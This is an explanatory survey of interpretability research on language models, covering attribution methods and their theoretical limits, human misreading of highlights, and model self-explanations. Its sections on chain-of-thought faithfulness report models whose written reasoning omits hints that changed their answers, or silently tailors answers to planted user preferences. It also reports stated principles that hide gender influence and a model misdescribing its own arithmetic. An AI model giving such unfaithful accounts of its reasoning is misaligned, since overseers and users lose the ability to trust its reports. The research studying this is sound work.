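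Although the scores failed to add up, they still ranked the inputs usefully. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the logit fell faster than with a random order for 91% of the output tokens.

The 36% on the chat template is harder to interpret. Nguyen attributes much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which draws a lot of the model's attention but carries no content. Some researchers leave such markers out when they scale their scores. But a high score on an apparently empty token isn't always a mistake. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports high scores on spaces and separators in models that reason step by step. In one example, an edit at one such token shifted the model's answers, so the model was evidently using that position. Users would find these scores hard to understand, but a tool that hid them would leave out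 positions that affect the model's answers.

### Asking why "she" and not "he"

The user in the nurse example isn't asking why the model wrote a pronoun at all. But an attribution for "she" covers everything that made the word likely, including the grammar of the sentence. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining the difference between two possible outputs instead. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* had done something similar for classifiers a year earlier, with questions such as why a person is a dentist rather than a surgeon. For language models, the change is simple:

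contrastive score of a token = its score for "she" − its score for "he"

This holds for gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values alike. Invented figures for the nurse sentence show what it does.

| Token | Score for "she" | Score for "he" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| nurse | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| said | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| that | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
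| Total | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The token "that" has the highest score for "she" alone, because a pronoun often follows it. Yin and Neubig likewise found that ordinary methods often gave the highest score to the token just before the prediction. In the contrastive column, the shared evidence from "that" cancels out, leaving only "nurse".

The choice between logits and log probabilities, one of Nguyen's five, changed the ranking of the prompt tokens in OLMoE, but it doesn't affect a contrastive score. The softmax total cancels when two tokens are compared, so the gap between "she" and "he" is the same in both.

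Yin and Neubig tested the idea on the open models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using sentences in which grammar determines the right word. Overall, contrastive scores picked out the relevant evidence better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. When GPT-2 had to choose the gender of a pronoun, the influential words were often names such as "Veronica" and other gendered words such as "he".

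The benefit for people was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input scores and 65.6% with the contrastive version. When the model had made a mistake, they were right only 52.3% of the time even with the contrastive scores, barely better than chance.

Later work has shown that the benefit of contrastive scores depends on the task. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) trained models to assign short biographies to one of five medical occupations. For two of the three model families, contrastive and ordinary scores ranked the words in much the same order, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.93. With only five labels, evidence for "nurse" is largely evidence against the rest. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and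 the researchers expect contrast to be more useful there. They also found gendered words among the five highest-scoring words for nurses and surgeons, while people who marked the relevant words by hand chose none. Ordinary attribution was enough to reveal this link from gender to occupation, which is the reverse of the earlier nurse link.

The formula for the contrast matters as well. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that translate English speech into languages where adjectives have a gender. "I am curious", for example, becomes "curiosa" or "curioso" in Italian depending on the speaker. A common formula subtracts changes in probability, which is misleading when one option is much more likely than the other. Suppose that hiding a word cuts "she" from 60% to 30% and "he" from 1% to 0.5%. The formula gives that word a score of 29.5 percentage points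 for the choice of "she" over "he", although "she" is 60 times as likely as "he" both before and after. The paper instead measures the change in the share of "she" in the two probabilities combined. That share stays the same in this case, so the word scores zero. In English-to-French translation, scores from the common formula had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive scores, so they were hardly contrastive. Scores from the new formula had a correlation of 0.33.

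To check the new scores, the researchers silenced the highest-scoring 5% of the audio features. Among the words the system still translated in one gender or the other, over 70% of the feminine forms became masculine. Masculine forms changed at most about 30% of the time. Conti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the system may default to the masculine unless something in the voice indicates the feminine. If so, the masculine forms would not depend on a sound that could be removed.

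Any attribution method that measures from a baseline leaves a model's default preference out of its scores. If a model already prefers "he" at the baseline, that preference is part of f(b), and the scores divide up only what the input adds to it. The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 picked "he" for nearly every occupation, and every token might get a small score even if the model strongly prefers "he".

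Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the method to real mistakes by models with fewer than eight billion parameters, using it to explain the logit gap between the first wrong token in an answer and a better alternative. In one case, a small Qwen3 model used a comma even though the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma, whereas in a larger Qwen3 model it clearly did. In tests of coding, instruction-following and multi-step tasks, the input scores let the researchers see what had gone wrong in most of the cases they examined, but many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. These judgments depend on people interpreting the attribution maps, but a separate test also supports the scores. Masking about two of the top-scoring tokens, on average, was enough to turn the model away from its error.

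Tan and colleagues analyzed a failure only if it had a single wrong token, a replacement that would lead to a correct answer, and a clear gap between the two tokens' logits. Only 17% to 41% of the failures qualified, depending on the test. The nurse sentence is an easy case because "he" is the obvious alternative to "she". A user who asks why a model wrote a whole paragraph that stereotypes nurses has no such pair of words to compare.

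## Why does a correct attribution leave the mechanism open?

Suppose a method produces flawless scores for the nurse sentence. The attribution setting is clear, the scores add up to the right total, and "nurse" gets nearly all the credit for "she" over "he". The user still can't work out from these scores what happens inside the model. The designers of the best-known methods deliberately chose scores that don't depend on the model's internal steps.

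### Two models with the same scores

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical scores, a condition called implementation invariance. They reason that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so the network's internal details are irrelevant. They also note that training can produce different parameters that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for scores to depend on such "unimportant aspects" of a model.

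Mechanistic questions are about exactly those aspects. For example, two tiny models could each choose between "she" and "he". The variable n is 1 if the sentence contains "nurse" and 0 otherwise, and m is the same for "mother". The gap is a model's score for "she" minus its score for "he".

Model A: female = n + m, then gap = 2 × female

Model B: gap = 2n + 2m

Suppose that, for any given sentence, models A and B prefer "she" by the same amount. Model A has an internal "female" feature that responds to both "nurse" and "mother", while model B goes directly from each word to "she". With a baseline in which neither word is present, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give "nurse" a score of 2 in "The nurse said that" for either model. The difference in mechanism matters to a developer who wants to remove the link between "nurse" and "she". Switching off the "female" feature in model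 A would also stop it from preferring "she" for mothers, and model B has no such feature.

Collecting more scores wouldn't help. Even the scores for every possible sentence, measured from every possible baseline, would be the same for both models.

Two trained language models are very unlikely to agree on every input, but an attribution method uses only a small part of a model's behaviour. If the software replaces absent words with a fixed substitute, the Shapley values for a four-word sentence depend on just 16 outputs. Any two models that agree on those 16 outputs get the same scores, even if they differ on other inputs and use different mechanisms.

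Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of real, if very small, networks with two inputs. Both use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The first network applies ReLU to x₁ and then subtracts 1, while the second subtracts 1 before applying ReLU. Their intermediate values differ whenever x₁ is below 1, but the final ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in each network.

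Some methods do give the two networks different scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, so their results depend on how the layers are arranged. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that scores from a method without implementation invariance may carry information about a network's architecture. But the output is still one number per token, and a user who sees a score of 1.5 for "nurse" can't tell from it whether the network has a "female" feature.

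### When a positive score points the wrong way

Attribution scores don't reveal the internal steps, and they can also fail to show what would happen if the input changed, although people often use them for this. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that conclusions drawn from the scores about the effect of such changes can be no better than guesses. It cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

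Two functions can get the same correct attribution even though they respond differently to a change in input. Let f(x) be the smaller of x and 4 − x, which rises until x = 2 and then falls, and let g(x) = x/3. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 3. Completeness requires the attribution scores to add up to this difference, so the single input x gets a score of +1 for both functions. But raising x from 3 to 3.5 lowers f to 0.5 and raises g to about 1.17.

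The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and a second condition, linearity. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, linearity requires each input to get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

The proof also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline is outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The possible models must also include piecewise linear functions with only a few pieces, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent.

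Now suppose a user wants to decide whether the output rises or falls as x increases slightly, and may use the scores in any way at all. Call "rises" the default answer. Specificity is the probability of keeping the default when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "falls" is true. Both are measured on the model that is hardest for the user's rule. The theorem states that

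specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already adds up to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that a model with any given behaviour near the input can have any score. In the one-input example, the score is f(3) − f(0). Redrawing the function between 0 and 2 so that f(0) is 6 would change the score from +1 to −5 without changing the function's behaviour near x = 3.

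The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient does not depend on the baseline. At x = 3 the gradient is −1, which correctly indicates that a small increase in x lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always determine whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. It can fail for larger changes, for example where the output is flat at the input but not further away.

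A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead people about the models they use. The researchers therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and on three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether the scores could predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

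None of these tests involved language, and deleting a word differs in kind from slightly changing a number. The researchers say their proof extends to inputs with discrete values, provided there are more than a few, but a word that is either present or absent has only two.

Deletion has the same problem, though. The two imaginary models for "The gentle nurse said that" had identical scores, but deleting "gentle" leaves an output of 0 in one and 0.5 in the other, so a user who has only the scores can't predict the output after the deletion.

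A simple remedy is to make the change and run the model again. One extra run is enough to see what happens without "gentle". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing, though it takes many runs when the question covers many inputs at once. For ten features and changes of up to 5%, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time with no false alarms, as long as the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

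### What the rankings are still good for

Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, where completeness failed. This exception doesn't help users much, because scores that fail completeness have no guarantee of their own.

The rankings did better, beating random ones for 91% of output tokens in the deletion test described earlier and for 78% in the reverse test, which puts tokens back in order of their scores. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

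These results are compatible with the theorem, because placing influential words near the top of a list is easier than predicting what one particular change will do, and a random order is a low standard for comparison. A user who wants to know where to look in a long prompt can reasonably start with the highest scores, but the scores are much less useful for predicting what the model would write if the nurse were a surgeon.

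### Why word scores don't add up in a transformer

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot be additive except in trivial cases. An additive model gives each word a fixed weight and outputs the sum of the weights. It is natural to read a score of 1.7 for "nurse" as meaning that removing the word would reduce the lead of "she" by 1.7 points, but that reading assumes the model is additive.

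The proof uses a text that repeats a single word. In an additive model with a weight of 1 for "nurse", the text "nurse" gives 1, "nurse nurse" gives 2, and so on. In a transformer, each attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If all the tokens are the same, the head averages identical lists of numbers and produces that same list, however many there are. Every later layer therefore receives the same input for one "nurse" as for ten. The output never changes, so it cannot be a sum that grows with each word.

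The proof leaves out one part of real models. Most transformers also receive information about each token's position, which would in principle let them count repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, and they tested this on unmodified versions of GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. (BERT is an older Google model that researchers often use for classifying text, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of it.)

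In one experiment, researchers trained transformers on texts made from ten words, each with a fixed weight. The texts averaged 15 words and were labelled according to the sum of their words' weights. Under this rule, each repetition of "perfect" should change the sum by the same amount, but the transformers gave almost the same output however often the word was repeated, and adding layers didn't help. Such repetitive texts must have been very rare in the training data, but simpler networks without attention learned the additive rule fairly well.

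The researchers propose replacing the single score with two. A token's value v is the output it would produce on its own, and its importance s determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

output = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "nurse" has a value of 2 and an exp(s) of 3, while "The", "said" and "that" each have a value of 0 and an exp(s) of 1. On its own, "nurse" gives an output of 2. In the full sentence, its share of the total exp(s) is 3/6, so the output is 1. Adding another word like "The" would reduce the output to about 0.86, even though that word's value is 0. No single score for "nurse" could describe all three cases.

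When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words from a text, this formula predicted the models' new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next-best method. But they fit the two scores using only a model's outputs. Although the formula resembles attention, its weights are not the model's attention weights. It also could not be used to distinguish model A from model B.

Their deletion tests were also less favourable to Integrated Gradients than Nguyen's. On film reviews, the average scores across the three transformers were 0.032 for SHAP, 0.094 for LIME, 0.502 for Integrated Gradients and 0.537 for plain gradients, where lower is better. So a method that ranks words usefully for one model and task may rank them poorly for another.

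### Preferences that come from the method

Attribution scores can also reflect the method that produced them. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for this effect by training models on data with nothing to learn. In one dataset, every text was a random series of 20 full stops and commas with a random label, and the trained models classified no better than chance. The texts held no evidence for the labels, so no position or punctuation mark should have received the top score more often than the others.

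One study tested six attribution methods on two models, retraining each model ten times. In every combination of method and model, it found patterns that chance could not explain. On ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. Integrated Gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

Part of this may come from the models, since a network trained on noise can still end up with arbitrary habits. But the six methods did not all show the same pattern on the same model, so the model can't be the only source. The method that differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased. This held for the artificial texts and for a second task with real English sentences, in which the models had to recognise statements about cause and effect. The newer model was not consistently less biased than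 the older one.

A high score on the last word of "The nurse said that" may arise because the method tends to favour that position. Comparing several methods can help, though agreement between them doesn't prove them right.

### What readers add to a highlight

Most tools show attribution scores by highlighting the words, with a stronger colour for a higher score. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use research on how people explain each other's actions to predict how people will misread such highlights.

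If a man robs a bank, people want to know what led him to do it (an illness, say), what he was thinking (he needed money for treatment), and what would have changed the outcome. They tend to ask the same questions about computer systems. A highlight marks a part of the input that influenced the model, which is like identifying the illness. It doesn't show how the model represents that part or which alternative would have changed the output, so readers fill in both from their own experience.

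Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that reads "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a model classifies as positive. If the explanation highlights "Mexican", one reader may assume that the model responds to the country and would react differently to "Indian". Another may assume that it responds to the type of food and would react differently to "fish". The two readers can agree on which words mattered and still predict different behavior.

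The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 picks "she" for surgeons as well as nurses. Most readers who saw only a highlight on "nurse" would probably conclude that the model associates nurses with women, and would wrongly expect it to write "he" for a surgeon.

This account is conceptual and describes an imaginary reader, but a small study of real readers is consistent with it. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), eight participants saw highlighted words that helped a model identify fake reviews, and all eight found the words confusing on their own. They tried to work out why the model had used them, and when they failed, they either ignored the words or made up reasons with no basis in the model's behaviour.

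The researchers then had a language model suggest broader patterns in the language that might connect the words. All eight began to reason about these patterns instead of single words. One said the explanations increased confidence only when the reasoning made sense, which tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether highlights help people predict a model's behaviour. Participants guessed whether a model would classify each hotel review as genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the model less confident. They saw highlights during practice but not in the test. For a BERT model, highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients gave no clear advantage over having none, in either guessing or editing. Participants did pay attention to the highlights, and made over 40% of their edits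 in highlighted passages.

The researchers trained a much simpler model, which gives each word a fixed weight, to imitate BERT. Participants who saw the simpler model's weights and most influential words did become significantly better at manipulating BERT. These words may have been more useful than highlights because they apply to all reviews, whereas a highlight concerns only one. The simpler model shares none of BERT's internal steps, so people can learn to predict and influence a model without knowing its mechanism.

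Highlights may work better in other forms. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used one language model to predict how another would answer altered questions. The predictor did better when it received a written description of the sentence with the highest attribution score. Having another model rewrite the top evidence in more fluent prose brought only very small gains. Attribution scores can evidently carry some information about counterfactuals, but this experiment doesn't show that people could use it.

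People can also misjudge the strength of the highlight itself. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 people looked at short reviews in which the researchers had coloured the words at random. They rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been to the model. The colour had by far the largest effect on their ratings, as it should, but they also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words with a strong positive or negative meaning.

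The effect of meaning suggests that people were partly rating what they would have found important. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. The effect of word length also appeared in a German version and in one with real Integrated Gradients scores. It disappeared when the researchers used bar charts instead of colours, so better design can correct some of these errors.

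*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment with 100 people, which found that the colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. When the colours were random, a word like "York" could seem more important if "New" beside it had a strong colour, while a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. Neighbours also affected the ratings when the colours came from SHAP scores, though in a different pattern.

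Even trained researchers can read more into the scores than they show. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, researchers treated the scores as facts about the world rather than about the model, for example by concluding which smartphone features customers prefer.

In simulations where the true effects were known, SHAP scores often had the wrong sign. One reason is that SHAP compares a feature's value with its average. If advertising raises sales, a shop that advertises less than average gets a negative score for advertising, and a careless reader might conclude that advertising hurts sales. Ragodos and colleagues advise using such scores only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

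## Can the model be asked to explain itself?

A reader who sees only a highlight on "nurse" has to guess why the word mattered, but a chatbot user can ask. If a chatbot writes "she" after "The nurse said that" and the user asks why, it will usually give a fluent reason, perhaps that nursing is stereotypically female. The reason may be right, but the chatbot generates it the same way it generates any other text.

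### Another run of the same program

Sarkar (2024) writes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again on a text that includes the request and predicts the explanation token by token. Sarkar argues that the model cannot access its parameters, its training data or the numbers it computed earlier, so its explanation cannot describe them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but the explanation is still only a prediction. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to explain.

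Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases.

Sarkar's premise is too strong for a transformer, at least within one conversation. While the model writes its explanation, attention can still draw on the hidden states at "nurse" and "that", which helped to produce "she". Some information about the earlier computation is therefore available, but the model may not use it.

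An explanation can also be right without any such access. A model trained on the many texts that discuss stereotypes about nurses can give the stereotype as its reason, just as a person who has never looked inside a model could. The explanation is accurate if the stereotype did cause the "she", but the model's statement alone is poor evidence that it did.

Sarkar contrasts exoplanations with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which he says reflect a model's actual mechanism. Those methods do measure the model, but a measurement can still leave the mechanism undetermined, as it did with models A and B.

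### Carrying the one

Researchers can compare a model's self-explanation with its internal steps if they have traced those steps independently. Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95.

Circuit analysis, described in a later section, found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other computed the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

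The second path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the model also uses outside arithmetic. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the year became 1998. The last digit changed from 5 (6 + 9 = 15) to 8 (9 + 9 = 18), which is good evidence that the model was using the table.

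The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), as taught in schools. They repeated the analysis on the longer conversation and found the same features behind the answer, so the longer prompt hadn't made the model switch to the school method. The reply was partly right, since the 6 and the 9 did determine the final 5. But the 9 in the tens place came from combining that 5 with a rough estimate, not from carrying a 1.

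The researchers suggest that training shaped the addition circuit directly, whereas the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts. Attribution scores would not have revealed that the model's explanation was wrong, because "36" and "59" matter under either method of addition.

This example covers one sum by one older model, which explained its method after giving a one-word answer. If a model writes out the carrying before it gives the sum, the written digits become part of its input, and it may really get the answer by carrying.

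### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by planting a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not a sign of a more complete one.

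*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training than on size.

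A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will often miss the hint's influence.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Differences in scoring may therefore explain part of the gap between 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in one study and 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model in another.

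Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They gave the models cues about what the user would like to hear. In a scenario about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, for example, the cue might show that the user was liberal or conservative. Some cues summarized the user's views, while others were raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer them. The cues came either in the user's message or through a tool the model appeared to have called.

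The researchers counted only answers that took a stance on questions where the same model had stayed uncommitted without the cue. Depending on the type of cue, 43% to 58% of these answers followed the user's preference. The reasoning had to include an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the cue, not just a mention of it.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the message, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Someone whose assistant reads their email or notes may therefore get a tailored answer with no sign in the reasoning that it was tailored.

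Asking for more openness had mixed effects. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to name the source of all relevant information and state how it had shaped the answer. They measured how often answers were tailored to a preference with no acknowledgement of this in the reasoning. The difference in this rate between cues from a tool and cues in the message narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because unacknowledged tailoring became more common for cues in the message.

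Access to the reasoning also did little to help another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect tailored answers. It scored pairs of transcripts in which only one answer followed a planted preference, and gave that transcript the higher score 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the reasoning, it did at most two percentage points worse.

### When an omission is not a falsehood

A model can leave out a hint without misrepresenting its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a transformer computes many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account in words has to select and compress. On this view, the hint tests may detect incomplete explanations rather than unfaithful ones. The version published in 2026 reports that models given larger budgets for generating text mentioned more of the hints, up to 90% in some settings. In some models,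 more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The paper also found that a hint can change an answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

This is a good reason not to treat 25% as the share of Claude's reasoning that is faithful. It is less reassuring for a user who wants to know what changed an answer, because if a hint changed it, the explanation needed to include that hint.

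*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, rather than as a narrative. If a model needs to write down intermediate results to solve a problem, those results will reveal some of its method, even if it describes itself inaccurately. But choosing "she" after "The nurse said that" takes a single token and no planning, so the scratchpad may contain nothing about that choice.

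### Predicting the next answer

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers have also applied this test to highlights. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, prefer it partly because the older tests only work if models fall for hints, and they expect better models to stop doing so. Results from Gema and colleagues suggest that planted preferences, at least, still sway recent open-weight models.

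Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, for example about a patient who differed in one or two details. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

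gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average. They helped least with moral dilemmas (6%) and most with diabetes (43%). Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, which made some of the remaining errors unavoidable, but this inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers checked.

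About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the altered question wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Gender evidently affected the choice, but a reader could not tell this from the stated principle.

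Someone investigating the nurse link should worry about this kind of explanation, although it was not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education was associated with more misleading explanations, but changing their sex or race was not. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures came from difficulty putting the reasoning into words rather than from an attempt to hide social bias.

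Even an explanation that predicts well can be wrong about the mechanism. Someone who believed Claude's account of carrying the one would correctly predict its answers to other sums whenever Claude got them right, but would learn nothing about the two parallel paths it uses to add.

People seem to benefit less than the predictor models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 700 predictions in each condition. Language models making the same kind of prediction gained about 15 or 30 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. The people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw the explanations.

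Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Some were misled by persuasive details. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, although the comparison did not imply this.

### What a model can report that an outsider cannot

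A self-explanation might help only because it describes the task sensibly, which any capable model could do. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more in all five families, but their gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger. The replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

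Part of the small advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write reasoning beforehand, also had an advantage of 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

Some researchers try to strengthen this ability through training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe which inputs activate particular internal features, rewarding descriptions consistent with the model's internal procedures. A small amount of training produced faithful descriptions that were significantly better than those from methods without training. The paper also proposes that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Barez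 and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis and count it among the core hypotheses of their field.

Training a model to explain itself changes it, so strictly speaking the trained version describes the model as it was before training. Explaining models also described features better the more similar they were to the model being explained. This supports the hypothesis that a model can explain itself better than other models can, since a model is most similar to itself, but it also suggests that the advantage could come simply from similarity.

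*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) critiques several studies in which models describe hidden states. In one, researchers insert a model's hidden states into a prompt designed to make it put their content into words. In another, they train "activation oracles", models that answer questions about lists of numbers taken from inside a model. A model already works with its own hidden states, whereas a different model first has to learn to read them. The paper therefore concludes that any advantage a model has in describing its own states comes from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

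A trained model could be useful if its descriptions of hidden states are accurate. For example, it might describe the hidden state at "nurse" as representing a woman who works in medicine. If correct, this description would establish what the hidden state represents, but not the mechanism involved.

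## What do attention maps and probes show about a word inside the model?

Researchers can study a model's hidden states without relying on the model's own description of them. An attention map shows where an attention head gets its information. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as gender, from hidden states. Both methods use numbers from inside the model, but people often conclude more than the results support.

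### Drawing an attention map

When GPT-2 processes "The nurse said that", each attention head computes three short lists of numbers from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update "that", the head compares the query at "that" with the keys at all four tokens. Softmax turns the results into four weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. For all tokens at once, the calculation is

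weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = weights × V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query.

An attention map shows the weights as a grid or as lines of varying thickness between words. One head might give "nurse" a weight of 0.7 and the other three tokens 0.1 each. The map leaves out the values, so it can't show whether the head is passing on gender, grammar or something else. If the value at "nurse" is close to zero, even a weight of 0.7 adds almost nothing to the head's output.

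### From "Labradoodle" to "dog"

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a kind of dog. A strong attention weight from "Labradoodle" to "dog" in a BERT head is evidence that the head represents this relation only if the hidden state at each position still stands for the word there, and a strong weight means the model uses what it receives.

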